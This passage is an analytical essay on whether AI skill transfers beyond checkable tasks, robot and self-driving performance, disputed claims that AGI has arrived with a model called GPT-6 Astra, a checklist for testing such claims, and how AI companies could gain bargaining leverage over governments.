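If skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked, developers only need to continue what they are doing. The best evidence that it does comes from AI companies' own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Its main finding, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March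 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Research involves many decisions that no program can check, so AI would have trouble doubling the pace of research if it were useless at such decisions.

Outsiders can't examine this finding closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The doubling is measured on an index of benchmark results, and benchmarks consist mostly of checkable tasks, so the argument is partly circular. AI could also have sped up the research by writing code and running experiments while people still chose the directions.

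*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how OpenAI's agents performed on real research assignments. In October 2026, they completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so whether a task involves code doesn't predict very well how an agent will do.

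The best opposing evidence is METR's pair of judgement tasks and the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work. Naam adds that this gap is growing. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. If skill carried over fully from benchmarks to real work, the two horizons would rise together.

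In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had described Mythos 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Checkability can't fully explain the unevenness. METR (2026) found that time horizons were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, even though a program can often check the result just as easily. METR attributes the shorter horizons partly to poor perception.

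Skill seems to carry over, but incompletely and with a delay. Models took about a year to move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar, although there was no automatic checker for good evaluations. Better reasoning and broader knowledge probably help with almost anything, but they don't give models a sense of which problem matters or which result to trust, and current training provides little feedback on either. Nobody knows yet how long the delay is. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because each measurement requires expert judges and the judges disagree.

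Developers can partly compensate for poor judgement where trials take little time or money. METR tests models on a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent with mediocre ideas can try hundreds of them and keep the ones that shorten training, much as OpenAI's model could fail on most of its 4,000 problems without the failures mattering much. Much AI research can be broken into experiments like that, which may be why it has sped up while Luna's shop was losing money. Luna had only one lease, and every bad order used up some of the $100,000.

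## Perception and action in the physical world

An AI researcher whose experiment fails loses little more than computing time, but a robot that drops a cup can't undo the mistake. Most definitions of AGI cover only mental work. The best-known exception is the coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The test is named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that robots would never manage it, as Gunz (2026) recounts in *The robot coffee test*.

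### Whether AGI needs a body

A system can fail at a physical task for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. A person who becomes paralysed can no longer make coffee but thinks as well as before, and a robot might have the right plan but fingers too weak to open a jar. AI that could do only office work would still have very large effects, so a definition of AGI that required good robot hands might be met too late to be useful.

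Making coffee in a strange house takes mental abilities that exams barely test. A robot has to guess which cupboard holds the mugs, work out how an unfamiliar machine operates and notice that the milk has gone off. Developers can't train it on every kitchen in advance. Foresight Institute describes this task, known as the coffee test, as a test of tool use and a special case of Nilsson's employment test.

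The paralysed person could still tell somebody else how to make coffee, which suggests a way to test the mind without the body. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes a trial from December 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 directed a person through the task. Claude made three mistakes that it couldn't recover from without the person's help. An experienced human would need about seven minutes, so Claude failed about once every 2.3 minutes of human work. If the risk of failure was constant, its 50% time horizon for making coffee was about 1.6 minutes.

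That is a very noisy estimate from one attempt by a model that is now old, but weak fingers can't explain the mistakes. Running the coffee test with a robot's hands and again with a person's would show how much of a failure is due to the body. The version with a person's hands seems fairer as a test of intelligence, but the robot's hands also matter for judging which jobs AI can take over.

### Seeing a screen and seeing a room

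Claude's directions could be only as good as its perception of the kitchen. Models have become much better at some visual tasks since then, as these scores from OpenAI show:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding the right control in a screenshot | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Doing jobs on a computer, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 83.3% | 95.9% |
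| OpenScore String Quartets | Transcribing printed music | 0.19 | 0.84 |

OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. The improvement in reading music is the most striking, since sheet music conveys a lot of information through the exact position of small marks. Progress on whole computer jobs was slower, though Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for Sol.

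An agent that finds the right control 92.7% of the time would get ten clicks in a row right only 47% of the time. Real agents can notice a wrong click and undo it, and most buttons are easier to find than the ones in this test. Still, small errors of perception add up over a long job, which fits the short time horizons that METR found for using a computer by sight.

Physical environments are harder for AI systems than digital ones. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) tested models from 2025 in a simulated household. GPT-5 identified the main goal of a task 92% of the time but often failed to locate the objects it needed, scoring only 51% on matching a description to the right object in the picture and 24% on detecting objects.

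This weakness looks fairly easy to train away, but in one case the training made another skill much worse. InternVL3, a small open model, scored 34% on matching objects, and a version trained on the household tasks scored 78%, well above GPT-5. The same training lowered its score on identifying which action had taken place, and on what, from 48% to 9%.

### From camera images to movements

Most general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and words and put out movements. One of them is π0.7, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines Google's Gemma 3, a language model with four billion weights, with an "action expert" of 860 million weights. Models of this kind work in a loop:

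1. Software cuts each camera image into small patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, the form in which a language model also receives words.
2. The language model processes the patches together with an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink".
3. The action expert combines the result with the current positions of the robot's joints, and generates a short series of movements, typically about a second's worth.
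4. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

Developers train the model mainly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the movements it outputs come closer to those the operators chose.

Such recordings are scarce because nobody makes them for any other purpose. People filled the internet with text for their own reasons, but they don't record the angle of every joint when they fold a towel. Each hour of robot data takes a working robot and an hour of somebody's time. A hundred full-time operators would produce about 200,000 hours a year, and much of that would be of little use to a robot with different arms. Varied data is also harder to collect. Ten hours in each of a hundred kitchens would teach a robot more about kitchens in general than a thousand hours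 in one, but would require access to a hundred homes.

Early demonstrations hid the difficulty robots have in unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence acknowledged in April 2025 that impressive robot videos often relied on training data from the same room or a very similar one.

### Trials in strange homes and at work

The best result from unfamiliar homes in 2026 came from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model finished the whole task in 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never seen. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds.

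A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The improvement from the human data is encouraging for developers, because people doing chores are much easier to find than robots doing them. But 56% is far from dependable. Gunz describes a strict form of the coffee test, in which the robot must succeed in three different homes without a mistake. If making coffee were as hard as Figure's tasks and the attempts were independent, a robot with a 56% success rate would pass only 18% of the time. Gunz puts the median expert forecast for passing at 2034.

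Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that showed the first signs of recombining skills from separate tasks, for example to use kitchen appliances that were new to it. The model also controlled a robot that folded laundry, although its training data had no examples of that robot doing so.

π0.7's success depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. In an early experiment with an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after the researchers spent half an hour improving their explanation, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The model evidently had the necessary skills already. But most people would have understood the first explanation, and users won't want to spend half an hour rewording a request.

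Older models did badly in tests by other researchers. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which rebuilds the same set-up in different laboratories, one robot model succeeded in 11 of 50 attempts at familiar tasks and 4 of 40 when the scenes had changed. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports an average success rate of 24% on unseen tasks. Results were uneven even on familiar tasks, where the model took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a piece onto a square peg.

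Workplaces are easier than homes because the task and the surroundings change less. One company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders reported faster work and higher success rates with each new version. It also reported "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", the people who step in when a robot gets stuck. New employees need training, but they don't usually need a dataset. By contrast, when Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October, it expected them to upload their own data and adapt the model to each application (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

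### A very good driver with a blind spot

Driving is the physical task at which AI has the strongest record. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less common.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that regulators require and published the data. An independent study similarly found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so the advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

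They also leave out freeways, where Waymo had trouble twice in 2026. After its cars entered construction zones in May, the company stopped freeway rides and updated its software to handle closures better. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars were about to return.

On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. ABC News (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and that Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo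 then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, though it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

A self-driving car can have an excellent average safety record and still fail every time it meets a rare situation. If an unusual road layout came up once in 100,000 miles, the car mishandled it every time, and one mistake in a hundred injured somebody, this would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. That is tiny compared with the gap of 3.1 between Waymo and human drivers.

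People handle many such situations by drawing on knowledge from outside driving. Someone who has never seen a particular arrangement of cones still knows that cones keep cars away from workers. The software update after May evidently didn't give Waymo's cars a rule that general. School buses may be a similar case. US regulators are investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing stopped buses, and most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

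This doesn't prove that people are better in construction zones. Human drivers also enter them by mistake, sometimes with fatal results, and a fair comparison would need the rate per freeway mile for both. But Waymo's errors follow a different pattern. Its cars all run much the same software, so thousands of them are likely to share any weakness found in one, and three cars made the same mistake on the same day. A good fix also reaches the whole fleet at once, which isn't possible with human drivers.

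The skill carried over little from city streets to freeways, though both call for many of the same abilities. Over 270 million miles of driving didn't prevent the failures on freeways. This matters for AGI because a system with human breadth would have to cope with rare situations in thousands of occupations, most of which offer far less practice than driving.

### Whether a system must learn from the senses

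Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, while people and animals learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it. A cat can judge a jump without any language, and much of what a cat or a small child knows is never written down because nobody needs to be told it. LeCun thinks a different kind of training would help.

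LeCun therefore wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current situation and a possible action. A robot with a good world model could plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before it moved. He thinks the model should predict events in abstract terms, such as that a dropped glass of water will break and wet the floor. He doesn't think it should predict every pixel of a video, since no one can foresee where each piece of glass will land.

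He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes alone. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and a person would need more than 100,000 years to read that text.

Bytes are a poor measure of what someone learns, because most of what a child sees is the same few rooms. LeCun answers that this repetition makes the world predictable enough to learn from. Blind children pose a more serious problem for the calculation, because they come to understand the world fully despite receiving almost none of the visual data it counts. But they have touch, hearing and movement, so their example doesn't show that text would be enough.

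Language-based models have since done things that LeCun thought they couldn't. In 2022 he gave the example of somebody pushing a table with an object on it. He said that no text explains that the object will move with the table, and that even a vastly larger language model would never learn this. Later models answer such questions easily. By 2026 GPT-6 Astra could also write programs that predicted how an unfamiliar game would respond to its moves, and each such program is a simple world model.

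Robot developers also find language models useful. Physical Intelligence builds on one, and it would have little reason to if training on language taught nothing relevant to the physical world. (This is weaker support for text than it seems, because Gemma 3 also learned from images.)

The results from robots fit LeCun's view better. Without the data on human behaviour, Figure's model did badly in unfamiliar homes, so the rest of its training was far from enough. *LEEVLA* (2026) found that a robot model that predicted how the scene would change connected what it saw with its instructions much more closely than a version that did not.

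LeCun's strongest claim, that a system trained mainly on language could never learn how objects behave, now looks wrong. He seems right, however, in his weaker claim that dependable physical action takes a great deal of learning from the senses, and developers already act on it by training language-based models on images, video and recorded movements. Researchers still disagree about whether language is a good place to start. A developer could test this by training two robot models of the same size on the same recordings, one built on a language model and the other on video prediction alone, and having both make coffee in 30 unfamiliar homes.

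## Claims that AGI has arrived and how to check them

People who say that AGI has already arrived are talking about mental work, so a robot's difficulty with physical tasks such as handling towels doesn't count against their claim. People made this claim well before GPT-6 Astra. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, compares that year's language models to ENIAC, the general-purpose computer of 1945. Later computers were far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC already had the key property of generality. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) counted the essay among many premature announcements. Altman had made another a few weeks earlier, perhaps as a joke, when he said that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, but he took it back within hours.

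### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful case that AGI is here comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which *Nature* published in February. The four of them work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their argument, which has four main steps:

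1. People judge each other's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and the same should hold for machines.
2. General intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It also doesn't require a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, enough for a Turing test. Next comes expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.
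4. Language models had reached the lower two tiers by early 2026. So if individual people have general intelligence, the models do too.

The argument has become stronger since then, because the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably belongs in the highest tier.

Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote several of the answers:

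- *Models have no picture of the world.* A system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- *Models have no body.* Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. People would also call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio.
- *Models don't set their own goals.* An oracle that gave accurate answers, but only when somebody asked, would still be intelligent.
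- *Models state falsehoods confidently.* People also have false memories and biases.
- *Models need far more examples than children do.* A chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year.

### What the Turing test measured

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it in its usual form. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decides which is the person. If interrogators choose the machine half the time, they can't tell the two apart.

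| System | Chosen as the human, with a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | – | 23% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With it, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators it was human more often than the real people did. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has also passed in Finland. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% belong to a separate prediction about machines around 2000 and aren't a pass mark.

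The models clearly passed, but the test is a poor measure of intelligence. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. ELIZA did as well as the far more capable GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they considered knowledge, a lack of it was one of the better signs that a witness was human.

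Chen and colleagues argue that a mind needn't be humanlike, but then use a test of humanlikeness as evidence. This weakens their argument only slightly, because the expert work is much better evidence.

### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent.

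This shows that behaviour can't define intelligence, but behaviour can still be good evidence of it. Jones and Bergen limited messages to 300 characters. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁴³ possible messages of that length, while the visible universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. No real machine could store the table, so a machine that replies sensibly to whatever people type must work out its replies in some other way. Maudlin accepts that the table is too big to build, but cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

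He makes a better point with an analogy about fruit. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but not if the shop also sells good imitations. Developers train models on human writing, so humanlike writing is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. Testers should therefore look for results that a model couldn't have copied, such as the mathematics of autumn 2026. Those results also count against the view that models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine their training text and so must fail on truly new problems.

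Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, that people and models aren't comparable black boxes, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism explains what a model does, so he sees no need to add intelligence to the explanation. He would accept that a system is AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

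No computer program could meet that standard, however capable it was. People would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Someone can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it finds a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of another reply in *Nature*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even new ones, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence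 was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that behavioural similarity alone gives no insight into the processes behind it. Their experiment suggests otherwise, because the difference showed up in behaviour when they tested the right cases. The result supports continuing to use behaviour as evidence and testing more kinds of it, especially where evidence is poor.

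Some of their other points are out of date, though their complaint about reliability still stands. They dismissed AI's mathematical results as quick recombinations of known techniques, often applied to obscure problems, but that description is hard to apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but time horizons have since grown to about a working week.

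### From "generally intelligent" to AGI

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues seem to change their definition. It first covers almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve a body, Chen and colleagues call requiring a body an anthropocentric bias, even though a definition based on what humans can do is already anthropocentric.

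The same problem affects their answer about learning. Two chess masters may be equally good at chess even if one trained for much longer, but learning a new job is itself one of the cognitive tasks people do, so a system that is much worse at it than a person falls short on that task, whatever it already knows.

Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia can still be highly intelligent. That's true, but an employer wouldn't say that this person could do almost all the mental work other people do. Chen and colleagues' argument is convincing if "general intelligence" means broad competence, but much weaker if it means matching people across the range of mental work. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's reply, similarly criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". It calls human-level intelligence a tangle of abilities, so the answer to the question in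 their title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks comparing LLMs with people is unfair because the models have far more data, memory and energy. He likens the claim that they have human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and saying "we achieved flight". This is a reasonable complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't affect which tasks a model can do. A projectile differs from a bird mainly because it can't steer or land, and critics would have to show that models have similar limits.

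### What Brockman and Huang said

In spring 2026, Brockman still spoke of AGI as something in the future, saying in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". At the briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he said that people might look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Fried reports that he also left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

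According to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. Huang, however, wrote a few days later that AGI had arrived with Astra's release.

Neither of them gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Brockman stressed Astra's ability to use a computer, often at superhuman speed, but a fast system isn't necessarily broad or dependable. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the agent tests in OpenAI's own results. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. On that index, Fable 5.1 would seem to have at least as good a claim to being AGI as Astra does.

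In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that Astra hadn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without such a definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI, so her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown that it is.

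Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Marcus answered Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on.

### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, checked Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. The table includes some of those tests, along with Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and results from other sources.

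| Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Only earlier GPT models | Untested |
| Lovelace test: create something that the system's designers can't account for | Only earlier GPT models | Untested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Near-perfect with OpenAI's adapter | Met, though ARC Prize says this doesn't prove AGI |
| Ten mental abilities of a well-educated adult | No official score | Untested |
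| Employment test and OpenAI's charter | Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all its work | Not met so far |
| Coffee test | No known attempt | Untested |
| Robot student test: earn a university degree | No known attempt | Untested |

The Turing test still counts as untested for Astra, even though weaker models have passed it, because new models don't improve at everything. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on several tests, including banking support and reasoning over long documents.

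Within days of the declarations, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warns against counting the discovery as Astra's. If one system passes five of ten tests and another passes the other five, neither has passed all ten.

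A developer could combine the systems with software that sends each task to the right one. Testers would then need to evaluate the whole combination, including its cost and its mistakes in choosing between systems. A commenter on Leiter Reports doubts that "an LLM" is a definite thing, because companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. For testing, it's enough to specify one set of weights and one harness and use them throughout.

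Pooling different people's abilities can also set the human standard too high. No single person matches both the best physicist and the best novelist, so a system that fell short of both could still be as capable as any individual.

### The ten tasks

The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Both men treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

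| Task | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film's plot, humour and characters | No direct test |
| Do the same for a new novel | No direct test |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | Mixed |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Strong for ARC Prize's small games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No direct test |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No test at that standard |
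| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No direct test |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | No direct test |
| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | Helped to improve a result on gaps between primes |
| Turn any written proof into a form that a computer can check | Strong: the Navier–Stokes proof |

The evidence on how often Astra invents facts is mixed. Its hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, where its predecessor's rate was 92%. The most relevant result for coding is its 57.9% score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is too low to call its coding reliable.

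There is therefore strong evidence that Astra can do only two of the tasks, far short of eight, mostly because nobody appears to have tested it on the others. It might well pass several of them. For example, a model that can do research mathematics seems quite capable of following a new novel.

Eight of the ten tasks is also a very high standard. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that did the other seven perfectly would still fail. Hardly any person could pass, so failing is weak evidence that a system is below human level. Passing would be much more informative, but the tasks include no long job in which the system has to learn as it goes.

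### When money depends on the word

For several years, a great deal of money depended on how Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. That definition is based on profit rather than ability, so even a brilliant system wouldn't qualify if nobody paid for it.

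The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel had verified one. If a partner received 20% of $30 billion in annual revenue, each year of delay would be worth $6 billion to it.

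A panel of experts would have been less biased than either company, but it would still have had to define AGI by choosing which tasks and which people to count. The losing side could have challenged every choice.

The companies later revised the agreement again and removed the clause. At the Astra briefing, Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. Removing the clause took away one reason to declare AGI too early, but it also left OpenAI with almost nothing to lose by declaring it. A year earlier, a declaration could have led to a review by a panel of experts.

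### Several milestones instead of one

Todd would prefer people to stop arguing about AGI and name the ability they mean. He lists several that could have large effects, including these:

- *Automating coding.* In the AI Futures Project's version, AI replaces an AI company's entire software engineering staff.
- *Automating AI research.* Todd suggests asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using AI or if it dismissed all its human researchers.
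- *Doing most remote work* at no more than a skilled person's price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes that model's gain on the Remote Labor Index as large and important.

Todd's list continues with automating science, automating the production of chips and solar panels, and finally doing most economically important tasks, including physical ones, more efficiently than people. Before Astra's release, he wrote that none of these had happened. Later results on real work and AI research still fall short of them. He estimated about a 25% chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029.

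Separate milestones are more useful than a single AGI threshold because systems can reach them at different times. A government that waited for an announcement of AGI might miss the automation of AI research.

Some milestones are still vague. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over a company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, but it is unclear whether "lead" means a difference or a ratio. Suppose the median researcher produces 10 useful results a year and the best produces 50. If the lead is a difference, the AI needs to produce 50 + 2 × 40, or 130. If it is a ratio, the best researcher leads the median by a factor of five, so the AI needs to lead the best researcher by that factor applied twice (5 × 5 = 25) and produce 1,250.

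### How to check a claim

1. *Get the definition.* Find out which tasks, which people and what level of performance the speaker means. If the speaker won't say, test the claim against a published definition and name it.
2. *Name one system.* Record the model's version, its harness, its tools and its cost, and leave out results from any other system.
3. *Mark each criterion as met, failed or untested.* A high score on one test is no reason to fill in the blanks on others.
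4. *Check who ran the tests, and save a dated copy of the results.* TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved versions of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found changes to five figures. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.
5. *Look for failures.* Have people outside the company search for ordinary tasks that the system can't do. A single failure, like the one Walsh expects, wouldn't refute a claim about "almost all" tasks, but a whole group of related failures might.
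6. *Apply the same standard to others.* If a rival model also passes, the claim isn't about one company's breakthrough. If most adults fail, the standard is too high to mark human level.
7. *Find out what the speaker gains.* A chief executive whose company sells the chips may still be right, but his word can't replace the missing test results.

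## How growing capability could give AI developers leverage over governments

An AI company can gain bargaining leverage over a government, even without AGI, if it sells something the government can't do without and can't get elsewhere. Bargaining leverage is the power to win better terms because the other side would lose more without a deal. The company could use it to get a higher price, lighter regulation, lower taxes or a say in how the army uses its models.

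### How two sides split a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two reasonable parties would divide the gains from a deal. When they can divide the gains freely, as with money, each side gets its outside option (what it could get with no deal) plus half of whatever remains. For a deal worth V in total:

company's share = c + (V − c − g) / 2

Suppose a government wants to use a company's AI in all its departments, and the deal would be worth 100 units to the two sides combined. If they don't reach a deal, the company gets c and the government gets g, which are their outside options.

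| Invented case | Government's outside option | Company's outside option | Left to split | Company gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals sell something nearly as good | 80 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| The company is far ahead | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| The company is far ahead, but the state can seize its assets | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

With close rivals, the deal adds only 10 units to what the two sides could get separately, so the company gains 5. When the rivals fall behind, the company's share triples, even though its product hasn't changed. In the last case, the state could take the company's computers and models and get 60 units of use from them, leaving the company nothing. The state can benefit without doing this, because the company will settle for 20 if it believes the threat.

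Better AI doesn't by itself give a company leverage over a government. If every company's models improve, so that the company's deal with the government is worth 200 and its rivals' offer is worth 180, the company still gets 15. If only its own models improve, so that the deal is worth 200 but the rivals' offer stays at 80, it gets 65.

Nash's rule assumes that both sides know all these numbers and can wait equally long for a deal. Governments often know less than the company, and an army at war can't wait.

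### What moves the numbers

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that governments will need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws, because AI now finds so many. Auditors may need it to detect automated fraud, and every army may need it to counter other armies' AI.

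An agency becomes more dependent when it gives up its old way of working. A tax office that has dismissed its clerks could be worse off after losing its AI than if it had never bought any. In the second case in the table, the government's outside option might then fall from 20 to −20, and the company would get 65.

When a government's AI supplier pulls ahead of its rivals, how much bargaining power the government loses depends on the task. A rival's model that is a year behind may be good enough to process pension claims. In defence, the government's model has to match the attacker's, so one that finds most of the flaws in a network may offer little protection against one that finds them all.

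Segal also points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. A company knows how good its unreleased models are, but officials have to guess, so they may pay too much or fall for a bluff.

Outsiders need a company's permission to learn more than it has made public. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

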